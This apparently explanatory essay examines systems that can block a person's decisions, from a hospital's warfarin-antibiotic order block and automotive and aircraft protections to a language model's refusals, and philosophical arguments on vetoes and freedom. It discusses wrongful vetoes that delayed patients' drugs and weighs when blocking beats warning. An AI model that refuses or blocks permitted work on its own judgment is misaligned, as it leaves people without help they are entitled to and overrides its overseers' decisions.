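# Human autonomy and accountability when an AI system can veto a person's decisions

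## What it means for an AI system to veto a person

Some automated systems can stop a person from carrying out a decision. Engineers have installed them in aircraft, cars and hospitals over several decades, mostly as fixed rules. Artificial intelligence (AI) widens the range of decisions that such systems can assess.

In August 2006, two hospitals in Philadelphia began a trial in which the ordering software blocked orders combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for about half of the clinicians. Warfarin keeps blood from clotting, and patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes what happened when a doctor ordered one of the drugs for a patient already taking the other. The software blocked the order and showed a pop-up message that the combination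 was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. The doctor could get around the block by telephoning the pharmacy or by entering in the window that the antibiotic was for preventing one particular kind of pneumonia.

The software was not AI in today's sense, since it only applied one rule about two drugs, but the people involved have the same roles as they would with a far more advanced system. The doctor is the **operator**, the person whose decision the system can block or advise on. In other settings, the operator may be a pilot, a driver or a soldier. The patient is an **affected person**, someone who bears the consequences of the operator's decision. The hospital, which already had a policy of warning doctors against the combination, is the **rule-setter**, the person or body that decides what the system will block. The doctor's disagreement is therefore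 with the hospital, which decided its position before the patient arrived, rather than with the computer.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that writing on human oversight of AI usually centres on the professional who uses the system, and much less on the affected person, whose case it is. In the Philadelphia trial, the patients had the most at stake. One waited three days for the antibiotic, a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive, and two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospitals' ethics board thought the four cases serious enough to end the trial early. Each was a **wrongful veto**, in which the system blocks an action that should have gone ahead. The opposite error is a **missed veto**, in which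 the system fails to block an action that it should have blocked. For example, if a patient's record had omitted the warfarin, the software would have let the antibiotic through.

### Veto, advice, takeover and command

A **veto** is the power to stop another's decision from taking effect, without the power to choose what happens instead. The Philadelphia software could hold up an order for the antibiotic but could not order a different one. **Advice** leaves the decision with the operator, who may act against the advice. To **override** is to set aside another's decision, and the word can be confusing unless one says who overrides whom. The software overrode the doctor's order, and a doctor who telephoned the pharmacy overrode the software.

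A veto also differs from taking over a task. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) gives two driving examples. In one, the car ahead slows sharply, the driver does not react, and the computer applies the brakes. In the other, the driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind, and the computer prevents the manoeuvre. Only the second is a veto, because the computer stops something the driver is trying to do. Drivers seem to feel the difference. In simulator experiments the paper reports, they readily accepted the automatic braking but did not fully accept a lane-change block they could not override, even though the simulated computer made no mistakes and the block prevented more accidents than a warning did.

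A command restricts the operator more than a veto does, because it tells the operator what to do and rules out everything else. In practice, the difference depends on how many options are open. A doctor who may not prescribe one antibiotic can often choose another. When there are only two options, forbidding one imposes the other, so a system that vetoes an umpire's call of "out" is in effect calling the ball "in".

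### The usual arrangement, reversed

In most writing on automation, the machine acts and a person can veto the action. The best-known statement of this idea is a 1978 scale by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were writing about remotely operated undersea vehicles. It ranks ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. At level 1, the person does the whole job. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it. At level 10, the computer does the whole job without asking and tells the person only if it is programmed to.

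The veto appears at level 6, where the person holds it. The scale has no level for the Philadelphia window, where the person selected the action and the computer stopped it, because it measures how much of the job the computer does. The doctor chose the drug and the dose with little help, which puts the case near the bottom of the scale even though the computer blocked the doctor's choice. A system can have a great deal of power to block a person's decisions while doing almost none of the work.

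Later schemes also give the human a veto over the machine. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) adapts the levels to the choice of targets. At the fourth of its five levels, a program selects the target and a human has a restricted time to veto the attack. In the EU's AI Act, *Article 14* (European Commission) will require that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. An amending law of July 2026, summarised in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, postponed the high-risk rules, so this requirement is not yet in force. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from a Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

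The same expectation applies to language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. *SpecEval* (2025), a method for testing these models against their developers' written rules of behaviour, includes a question about whether AI should make important decisions instead of humans. One of the answers it marks as bad describes a future in which humans have minimal "veto power".

Designers often state the principle without exceptions. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) says that automation must defer to people and always allow them to override it. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. The plane's automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it, and two crashes killed 346 people. But that automation, again a fixed-rule system, took control of the aircraft. An opponent of machine vetoes needs a further argument to show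 that a system that only withholds something is dangerous in the same way.

An AI system vetoing a person's decision differs from a person stopping a machine. A stop button should bring a machine to rest in a safe state, which many machines have. When an AI system blocks a doctor's order, there is no such state, because the patient's illness continues while the order waits. The system also cannot be held accountable for the veto afterwards, as a person who pressed a stop button could.

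### Four questions about any veto

Arrangements of this kind differ so much that general verdicts on them are worth little. Four questions are enough to describe most of them.

Vetoes differ in how much they cover. The Philadelphia rule covered a single pair of drugs. Other systems monitor everything a pilot does with the controls but act only at the extremes.

A **hard veto** is one the operator cannot override at the time, while a **soft veto** can be overridden with extra effort, a stated reason or a second person's approval. For the lane change, Inagaki and Sheridan describe one of each: a computer that ignores the driver's steering for a while, and one that stiffens the wheel but still lets the driver turn it by pushing harder. Hospitals use such terms more loosely, which can mislead. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a "hard-stop" may still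 let an order through after a call to a pharmacist or specialist, so it is a soft veto as defined here.

Systems differ in whether they show the operator that they have acted, and why. The Philadelphia window displayed the reason. With steering protection, Inagaki and Sheridan note, a driver who is not turning the wheel feels no resistance and may not know that the protection is active. A driver who then tries to turn and finds the wheel stiff has to work out whether the cause is a danger or a fault before deciding whether to push against it.

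The rules behind a veto may have several layers. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* follows a state law that limits prescriptions of opioid painkillers. The legislature set the limits, and hospital administrators chose how to build them into the records software, some with reminders and some with stronger measures. One administrator described alerts that left doctors unable to "prescribe for more than that". Under the same law, a doctor could therefore get a reminder in one hospital and a veto in another. The layers are harder to separate in a trained AI system, because the developer shapes its behaviour through examples and feedback and may not have written any rule that matches a particular refusal.

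*The Law of Stop* (2026) examines the human power to halt AI systems through similar questions: who holds the power, what triggers it, how others may contest it and who is liable when a stop is wrongful. Contestability and liability matter at least as much when an AI system stops a person, but they depend on the answers to the four descriptive questions. The table gives those answers for five systems.

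| System | What it covers | How hard it is to set aside | What the operator can see | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight envelope protection | Control inputs that would take an aircraft beyond its safe limits | Hard on Airbus airliners in normal operation; soft on the Boeing 777, where extra force prevails | The aircraft's response and, in some designs, resistance in the controls | Manufacturer, subject to aviation regulators |
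| Automatic braking | Driving on towards an obstacle | Often soft in design, but with only seconds to intervene | Usually a warning, then the braking itself | Manufacturer, subject to road-safety regulators |
| Prescription block (Philadelphia) | One pair of drugs | Soft: a telephone call or one accepted reason | The block and its reason | Hospital |
| Electronic line calling | Whether a ball was in or out | Hard for the umpire | The call, often with a reconstruction of the ball's path | The sport's governing body |
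| Language model's refusal | What a user asks the model to do | Varies: the user may rephrase or turn to another tool | The refusal, and sometimes a stated reason | Developer, sometimes with the business that deploys the model |

Flight envelope protection comes close to a pure veto, because the pilot still chooses where to fly and the computer discards only the part of an input that exceeds the limit. Automatic braking mostly takes over from the driver, and is a veto only when the driver has decided to carry on. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, doubts that a driver could realistically intervene in the few seconds the braking lasts. The prescription block holds up one order and leaves the doctor to find another treatment. When electronic line calling reviews an umpire's decision, it can replace the call with its opposite.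 A language model's refusal withholds the model's own help, which stops the user only if they have no other way to do the task.

Of the five, only the language model is entirely AI in today's sense. Envelope protection and prescription blocks apply fixed rules. Braking and line calling apply thresholds to sensor data, which some products first process with trained image recognition.

### Advice that the operator cannot afford to reject

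The table leaves out the **de facto veto**, which is advice that the operator is formally free to reject but that is, in practice, too risky for the operator to reject. It can arise without any designer intending it. Suppose a hospital installs software that estimates the risk of sending an emergency patient home. The doctor is free to disregard the estimate, but the hospital logs every disagreement. If a patient goes home against the estimate and dies, the family's lawyer will ask for the log. A doctor who expects this may admit the patient despite being confident that the patient is well.

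Not all advice is like this. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined alerts recommending treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, often to repeat the measurement or talk to the patient first, and overriding took little effort. A soft veto on duplicate laboratory tests suggests that behaviour can be very different when overriding takes a little more effort. Doctors who wanted the second test had to telephone the laboratory, and *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* reports that they did so for only 3% of the alerts. Many duplicate tests are unnecessary, and a doctor who reads the alert may simply agree with it, so the figure does not show how many doctors gave up a test that they still thought the patient needed.

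Not every influence on a decision is a de facto veto. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* observes that a system can shift an operator's attention and confidence without changing who holds formal authority. If a doctor comes to believe the system's risk estimate, for good reasons or bad, they have changed their mind. The influence becomes a de facto veto when the doctor complies with the estimate despite disbelieving it.

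### Autonomy, responsibility, accountability and liability

Discussions of these systems tend to conflate four further ideas. **Autonomy** here means a person's capacity to decide and act on their own reasons, and the term is not applied to machines. **Moral responsibility** is being a proper target of praise or blame for an outcome. **Accountability** is the obligation to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. **Legal liability** is exposure to what a court or regulator may order, such as damages or a penalty.

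Blame, accountability, liability and loss of autonomy can easily occur separately. Imagine that a Philadelphia patient had developed an infection while the antibiotic was on hold. The doctor who ordered the drug, met the block and telephoned a pharmacy that did not answer may deserve no blame, but might still have to explain the delay to a hospital committee. The hospital might owe damages, since the law can make an employer pay for harm without proof that the employer itself did anything blameworthy. And the block limited the doctor's autonomy as soon as the window appeared, whether or not anyone came to harm.

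An AI veto raises three questions. The first, about freedom, is whether a person loses something worth having when they cannot carry out a bad decision, and how repeated blocking affects their judgement and **sense of agency**, the feeling of being the author of one's actions and their effects.

A veto also raises the question of who is responsible, both for what the system blocked and for what it let through. Inagaki and Sheridan warn against blaming an operator who had full authority but too little time to use it. An operator without full authority has a stronger excuse. If whoever set the system's rules also acted reasonably, there may be a **responsibility gap**, a harm for which someone seemingly ought to be responsible though no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

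The last question is whether people still have **meaningful human control**, which means enough control that the system's behavior responds to human reasons and a person can be responsible for it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) states firmly that a design that blocks human decisions from taking effect undermines the core of such control. But the Philadelphia rule was also a human decision, and it took effect through the block. It is harder than the paper suggests to say whether a hospital's control over its software can make up for the control its doctors lose.

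## When a machine veto does more good than a warning

The rule that people must have final authority over automation has a counterpart in traffic law. Article 13.1 of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances". On a strict reading, no car may brake or resist the driver's steering based on its own assessment of the danger. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that the rule fails in some situations, and that even a machine that makes mistakes can do more good by acting than by warning.

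Their case rests on how people fail. A driver may overlook a hazard, misjudge it, or understand it but have too little time to act. A warning does not remove these limits, because the driver needs time to interpret it and may disregard it. Inagaki adds that a driver can have a reasonable explanation for ignoring a warning and still be wrong.

### Two kinds of mistake

The two driving examples in Inagaki and Sheridan's paper illustrate two general kinds of mistake: failing to do something necessary, such as braking, and doing something harmful, such as steering into the path of a faster car.

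The machine can respond to the first mistake by warning the driver or applying the brakes. For the second, it can warn the driver or apply the soft or hard veto on steering, which the paper calls soft and hard protection.

In either case the machine has to judge correctly whether the situation is dangerous and what the driver is doing about it. For braking, it checks the traffic first and checks the driver only if the traffic seems dangerous. For a lane change, it checks the driver first, since there is nothing to assess until the driver seems about to move over.

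The machine detects a dangerous situation with probability *d* and interprets the driver's behaviour correctly with probability *m*. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two checks fail independently, so both succeed with probability *d* × *m*. A warning also depends on the driver's response. A warned driver brakes with probability *r* and abandons a lane change with probability *b*. A driver who feels the wheel stiffen abandons the lane change with probability *s*. The chances of preventing an accident are then as follows.

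| Support | The driver fails to brake | The driver steers into danger |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | *d* × *m* × *r* | *d* × *m* × *b* |
| Soft protection | does not apply | *d* × *m* × *s* |
| Automatic braking or hard protection | *d* × *m* | *d* × *m* |

Drivers do not respond to every warning, so *r*, *b* and *s* are below 1, and the bottom row is the highest in each column. An inaccurate machine prevents few accidents either way, but it still prevents more by acting than by warning. If the two checks are not independent, for example because one dirty sensor could make both fail, the figures would change but the order of the rows would not, because the same machine error affects every row.

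The rest of the model covers needless interventions. Let *e* be the chance that the machine misclassifies a safe situation as dangerous. The chance of a needless intervention is then *e* × *m* whether the machine warns or acts, but the consequences are very different. Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, while a needless warning annoys the driver and erodes trust in the system. If a lane change is safe, a hard veto prevents it, a soft veto makes the driver push harder to complete it, and a warning causes only some irritation.

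Such mistakes are harder to avoid for lane changes than for braking. A car's electronics already register whether the driver is pressing the brake, but the machine has to infer early that the driver intends to change lanes, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror. Inagaki and Sheridan also doubt that designers can make *e* very small here. Engineers prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and drivers differ so much in skill and view of risk that no single threshold will suit them all.

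A machine can reduce *e* by waiting until the last possible moment to decide, because it can collect more information in the meantime. A warning has to come earlier to give the driver time to react, so it will be wrong more often than a veto. The formulas use the same *e* for both, which probably makes the warning look better than it is.

Drivers who tried these systems in a simulator still resisted the hard veto on lane changes, even though the simulated computer made no errors (*e* was zero) and so never blocked a safe lane change. False alarms therefore cannot explain their resistance, unless the drivers underestimated the computer's accuracy. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want to do.

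Two manoeuvres, emergency braking and lane changing, are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. A driver about to hit the car in front wants to stop as soon as the danger is clear, so automatic braking does what the driver would have wanted. A driver changing lanes believes the lane is free, and when the wheel does not respond, the system's intervention is the only sign that it isn't. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest the soft veto as a compromise. Inagaki notes that drivers sometimes prefer it to the hard veto, although it may not prevent every mistake.

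### Weighing the two errors against each other

Inagaki and Sheridan calculate how often each kind of support prevents an accident, but they describe the consequences of its mistakes only in words. The following extension, which is not in their paper, uses invented numbers to measure both on one scale.

Let *p* be the chance that the operator's intended action is unsafe. The machine flags an unsafe action with chance *t* and a safe one with chance *f*. (In the lane-change model, *t* is *d* × *m* and *f* is *e* × *m*.) The operator heeds a correct warning with chance *b* and a false one with chance *b′*. *L* is the loss when an unsafe action goes ahead, and *C* is the loss when the machine blocks a safe one.

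A hard veto and a warning lead to the same result whenever the machine raises no flag, and also whenever the operator would give way to a warning. They differ only when the machine flags an action and the operator would have carried on regardless. If the action was unsafe, the veto saves *L*. If it was safe, the veto costs *C*. A hard veto therefore does better than a warning when

*p* · *t* · (1 − *b*) · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · (1 − *b′*) · *C*

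Suppose that one action in 50 is unsafe, that the machine flags 95% of unsafe actions and 3% of safe ones, and that operators heed 60% of correct warnings and 40% of false ones. Out of 10,000 actions, 200 are unsafe, and the machine flags 190 of them. It also flags 294 of the 9,800 safe ones. If the machine only warns, operators carry on with 76 of the flagged unsafe actions and about 176 of the flagged safe ones. A hard veto would prevent those 76 unsafe actions, but it would also block the 176 or so safe ones.

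If blocking a safe action causes a loss of 1, the veto prevents losses of 7,600 and causes losses of 176, so it is much better than the warning. If each blocked safe action causes a loss of 50, the veto still prevents 7,600 but causes about 8,800, so the warning is better. The break-even point is a loss of about 43 per blocked safe action, though this figure changes greatly with the assumptions.

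| Change to the example | Value of *C* above which the warning is better |
|---|---|
| None | 43 |
| Operators give way to 60% of warnings, correct or false | 65 |
| Operators give way to 90% of correct warnings and 10% of false ones | 7 |
| One action in 1,000 is unsafe | 2 |
| The machine flags 0.3% of safe actions | 431 |

The case for leaving the decision with operators is strongest when they can tell a good warning from a bad one. This ability matters more than how obedient they are. A veto also does badly when dangers are rare, because even if the machine correctly flags 95% of unsafe actions, nearly all the actions it flags will be safe.

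A soft veto fits the same formula, with its own pair of chances in place of *b* and *b′*. Ideally, the extra effort deters only operators who are wrong. A driver who has not seen the car behind stops pushing when the wheel stiffens, while one who has checked the mirror pushes through. A soft veto that worked this way could beat both the warning and the hard veto, but one that mainly deterred people who were right could do worse than either.

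The formula treats *p* as fixed, but regulators have worried that it is not. In Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, a national programme that began in 1991, officials feared that drivers would stop paying attention to the road if the car performed every emergency action for them. According to Inagaki, this is why automatic emergency braking was designed to reduce collision damage rather than to avoid collisions. Such reliance would raise *p*, and the system would have to correct mistakes it had helped to cause.

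Inagaki doubts that this would happen with emergency braking. Drivers rarely see it work, so they have little experience to base trust on. They also gain nothing from relying on it, since it acts for only a few seconds, and they would be risking their lives. He is more concerned about systems for everyday driving, such as cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. Drivers repeatedly see these systems work well, and relying on them frees attention for other things.

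### A takeover that saves pilots

Nearly every term in the calculation is favourable for the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which pulls a fighter aircraft up when it is about to fly into the ground. The system applies fixed rules and is not AI in today's sense. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Three-quarters of deaths in the F-16 come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and the laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of these accidents.

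Auto-GCAS uses the aircraft's satellite position and a digital terrain map to compare its projected path with the ground ahead, and starts a recovery at the last instant. AFRL lists the conditions that lead pilots to fly into the ground, among them disorientation, distraction, fixation on a target and loss of consciousness under heavy acceleration. A warning is no use to an unconscious pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot from an allied country who passed out in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright, and months later the pilot met the engineers and test pilots who had worked on it.

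A false alarm usually takes up a few seconds of the pilot's time and perhaps spoils a practice run. The system keeps false alarms rare by waiting until the last instant to act, as Inagaki and Sheridan's point about timing would predict. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override the recovery, so a pilot with a good reason to fly very low can still do so.

The evidence from testing is good but incomplete. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 evaluated flights, with no failures. If those recoveries were representative of recoveries in service, the true failure rate would probably be below about 0.2%. That figure seems to measure whether the recoveries worked, not how often the system pulls up a pilot who had the aircraft under control. Pilots who found the system a nuisance would have a reason to switch it off.

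Like automatic braking, Auto-GCAS mostly does what the pilot has failed to do. But a pilot fixed on a target is awake and steering towards the ground, so pulling the aircraft up also stops something the pilot is doing. The line between failing to act and acting wrongly is therefore less sharp here than on the road. It may matter more that no pilot wants to hit the ground, and that any pilot who noticed the danger would immediately agree that the aircraft should pull up.

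### A veto on the flight controls

Flight envelope protection, also a fixed-rule system, is the clearer example of prohibition. If a pilot in an Airbus A320 pulls the stick fully back, the aircraft raises its nose only as far as it can without stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

Airbus has argued that the A320's protection against exceeding its limits makes pilots freer. The limit in a hard manoeuvre is 2.5 times the force of gravity, which few airline pilots have experienced. A pilot trying to avoid another aircraft would normally approach the limit cautiously, for fear of losing control. With the protection, the pilot can move the stick all the way at once and get the hardest manoeuvre the aircraft can safely make.

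The ditching of US Airways Flight 1549 in the Hudson River in January 2009 gives this argument some support. Both engines had failed, and in the last 150 feet the aircraft was slow enough to activate the protection. The US accident investigators found that the protection kept the captain from reaching the steepest angle the wing could theoretically have managed, but also let him pull the stick fully back without any risk of stalling.

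Critics point to a case in which a pilot needed to break the limits. In 1985 a Boeing 747 without such protection fell into a near-vertical dive off San Francisco. The crew recovered by pulling an estimated 5.5 times the force of gravity, more than twice the design limit, and damaged the tail. A hard veto would have forbidden that manoeuvre. Airbus replied that an A320 would never have entered the dive, because the same protection would have kept it level. Limits on rudder movements could also have prevented a crash in November 2001, when the tail fin of an American Airlines Airbus A300 broke off after the pilot moved the rudder excessively.

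Individual flights cannot settle this dispute, because the answer depends on how often pilots exceed the limits by mistake and how often they have to exceed them. Pilots have to exceed them so rarely that both sides are arguing over a handful of incidents. The protection's successes are also hard to count, because a flight on which it prevented a stall looks much like any other.

Qantas Flight 72 shows what can happen when the machine is wrong. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending false readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The flight control computers responded as if the aircraft were close to stalling and twice pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling, and more than 100 of the 315 on board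 were injured.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the failure to a flaw in how the computers filtered the readings. It knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. So *f* was extremely small, and the record does not show that airliners would be safer without protection. But the word "veto" tends to hide how much harm an error can do. To enforce a limit on the pilot, the computers have to be able to move the control surfaces themselves, so a false alarm can do far more than block a manoeuvre, as it did in this accident. The faulty automation on the Boeing 737 MAX could also move the control surfaces.

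An obvious remedy is to switch the protection off when the data look doubtful, as Airbus aircraft do in some conditions, but this can remove the protection when the crew needs it. In June 2009 ice probably blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the stall protection switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft without recognising the stall, and everyone on board died.

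### A veto that hospitals withdrew

In hospitals, blocking a good decision can do as much harm as letting a bad one through. The Philadelphia trial is the best test of a veto under these conditions, because the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the block or a control group. Strom and Schinnar counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of 194 blocks, compared with 13.5% of 148 comparable orders in the control group.

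According to the trial's investigators, clinicians in the control group got the hospital's existing service, in which a pharmacist telephoned to warn them about bleeding. The trial therefore compared a soft veto by software with advice from a person. If some of those calls came after the ten minutes were up, any change of mind they produced would not have counted. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm than Good?* instead describes the control group as getting an ordinary pop-up warning, and other summaries have compared the block with "ordinary alerts".

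The measure also seems to count a doctor as a failure for following the message's instructions and reordering warfarin within ten minutes. The message told doctors ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first, after which the order would go through. This flaw may matter a good deal, since HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* reports that warfarin was the drug in 78 of the 83 reorders after a block. The effect also faded, with compliance highest in the first three months and falling steadily afterwards, though the two groups still differed at the end.

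Still, the block clearly changed what doctors did. For every 100 orders that triggered it, doctors dropped about 44 more than they did with the telephone call. The formula depends on how many of those 44 were unsafe, but the trial recorded only whether doctors gave way, not whether they were right to, so it does not separate *b* from *b′*. It also did not count the bleeding that the block prevented. Strom and Schinnar say that counting it would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs, and that it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

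However, four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered a block received their treatment late or not at all. Accounts conflict on whether they were harmed. Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial, said that none of the four came to harm. Brian Strom, who led the research, said in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* that the block "actually hurt people", and told HealthExec that it had "caused harm". The patients' records showed no resulting infection or clot, so they do not support Strom's wording. The fairest description is that the four patients were put at real risk by going without drugs they needed, and were lucky to avoid harm.

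David Bates, a physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, wrote an editorial to accompany the trial. HCPLive reports that he worried most about the delayed antibiotic, the best single drug for some serious infections. He thought that for patients with these infections, going without it was more dangerous than taking it with warfarin, which means *C* was larger than *L* in the formula. With losses like that, a warning does more good than a veto in every row of the table except the last, where the machine hardly ever flags a safe action. But *C* is an average over all the good orders that the block stops, and many of those patients could presumably take another antibiotic without much trouble.

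Strom thought the delays probably occurred because doctors meant to telephone the pharmacy, got distracted and never made the call. If so, whether an order got past the block depended on how busy the doctor was rather than on how good the reason for the order was. A soft veto can do worse than a warning in this way. Strom concluded that hospitals should use such blocks "extremely judiciously", and gave the example of a pregnant woman prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. A block is easy to justify in that case because the harm is terrible and nobody needs the drug urgently.

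The ethics board's change of mind shows how unreliable intuition is about such blocks. At first the board was so sure the block would work that it questioned whether denying it to the control group was ethical. Six months later it stopped the trial to protect the patients who had the block. Penn Medicine says the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call.

Later evidence is more favourable to blocks, though few studies compare them with warnings. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reviewed 32 studies of "hard stops", a term that again covers some soft vetoes. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, 11 of the 15 studies of how care was delivered found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. Four studies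 compared hard stops with alerts that doctors could override by giving a reason, and the hard stops did better in three and no differently in the fourth.

No study compared how often the two kinds of alert harmed patients, so the formula lacks its most important number, the harm done by wrongful vetoes. The review did find that doctors work around blocks they dislike. After one hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a template, they avoided the template. In another study, the researchers suspected staff of entering false data to stay below the threshold for a block. A veto depends on the information operators give it, and if they resent it, that information may be worse than what they would have given a warning system. Acceptance was better where hospitals involved doctors in the design, revised the alerts quickly and used few of them.

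In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts of every kind. Prescribing improved in 58 of them, but only about one in six studies reported patient outcomes, and most fell short of the reviewers' quality standards. The benefits also looked smaller in the stronger designs, with better prescribing in 8 of 13 randomised trials compared with 50 of 56 other studies. Bell and colleagues include the Philadelphia trial and class its delays as not detrimental.

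Clinicians can dismiss warnings, a weakness the trial set out to fix. TechTarget cites research in which clinicians immediately dismissed up to 95% of alerts, which would put *b* very low. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts because there are too many or because too few are relevant. Ray and Wilson (2026), in a review of earlier reviews, found that researchers have no clear criteria for identifying it. A high dismissal rate does not prove alert fatigue, since a doctor who dismisses 95 useless alerts out of 100 is doing nothing wrong. If most alerts are useless, turning them into vetoes would only make the mistakes more harmful. It would be better to remove the useless alerts first and then see whether doctors still ignore the rest.

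### What the calculation leaves out

The formula is based on averages, which may not fit the case an operator is deciding. In the invented example, 39% of flagged actions are unsafe, which is a sensible estimate of the risk for anyone who knows only that an action was flagged. Penn Medicine reports that some 300 patients a year still receive warfarin and the antibiotic together at the Philadelphia hospitals, sometimes for good reason, as with patients who have HIV. A doctor who knows why a patient needs both drugs, and has arranged daily blood checks, can be far more confident than the average suggests, but a hard veto blocks that doctor as well as one who is guessing.

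Rule-setters can write exceptions for the reasons they foresee, but they can't foresee every reason. The Philadelphia software had an exception for preventing a particular pneumonia, and doctors used it for only seven alerts. In 1994 a hijacker attacked the crew of a FedEx cargo plane, intending to crash it. The pilots threw the aircraft into violent manoeuvres to keep him off balance, and they landed safely. The plane, a DC-10, had no envelope protection, and a hard veto on those manoeuvres might have led to the pilots' deaths. A machine with more information could take account of more such cases, but the operator will sometimes know something that the machine has not been told.

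The formula also leaves out the value of deciding for oneself. To include it, one could add a loss *v* each time the veto stops an operator who would have carried on, whether or not the operator was right. In the example, this happens about 252 times in 10,000 actions. With *C* at 1, the veto keeps its advantage until *v* reaches about 29, nearly a third of the loss from an unsafe action. The drivers in the simulator seem to have valued having the choice, since an error-free computer took nothing else from them. Whether the value they placed on it was reasonable, and whether people lose anything by being unable to make a bad decision, can't be settled by arithmetic.

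## Whether a person who cannot do wrong is still free

A veto that never made a mistake would still stop people from doing what they had decided to do. To find out whether that is a loss in itself, the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined such a veto in *Moral enhancement, freedom and the God Machine* (2012). Their God Machine is a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can alter them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) explains that it acts only to prevent grossly immoral acts such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide on such an act, or has just done so, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It ignores petty theft, because Persson and Savulescu regard any interference with freedom as bad in itself, and acceptable only when it prevents something worse.

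They do not expect anyone to build the machine. They want to know whether there is a good reason for most people's dislike of it.

### The argument from an idle veto

Their defence of the machine draws on Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), which attacked the principle that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt called this the principle of alternate possibilities. Nearly everyone accepted it at the time, and it fits ordinary practice, since people usually excuse someone who had no choice.

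In Frankfurt's counterexample, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will make him decide in favour of it, by a threat, by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides to perform the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a machine programmed to do the same could take Black's place.

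Persson and Savulescu imagine a mechanism of this kind in a person's brain, set to prevent wrong decisions. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Whether a person is responsible for a decision, and deserves praise for it, depends on what actually led to the decision.
2. A veto that stayed idle played no part in leading to it.
3. A person who chose well under an idle veto is therefore as responsible and as praiseworthy as someone who chose well for the same reasons without one.

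An unused veto plays no part in a person's decision, almost by definition, as long as the person doesn't know about it. The claim that only the actual causes of an action matter to responsibility is more controversial. Frankfurt defends it by pointing out that everything would have happened the same way if Black had not existed. "I had no choice" is normally a good excuse because it explains why someone acted, but it does not explain what Jones did. Frankfurt therefore proposes the narrower principle that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise.

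Philosophers still disagree about whether the counterexample works, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020). An influential objection concerns how Black knows what Jones will decide. Suppose Black predicts the decision from a twitch in Jones's face. If the twitch guarantees the decision, then the decision was settled before Jones made it, and many defenders of the principle will deny that he is responsible. If the twitch doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise after it.

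The philosopher Derk Pereboom answers with the case of a man who is considering an illegal tax deduction. The man could change his mind only if a strong moral reason occurred to him. One might occur to him at any moment, but if it did, a device in his brain would make him cheat. None does, and he cheats without the device intervening. Nothing guaranteed his decision, but he never reached a point from which he could have decided to be honest. Critics have found fault with this case too.

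### The freedom to fall

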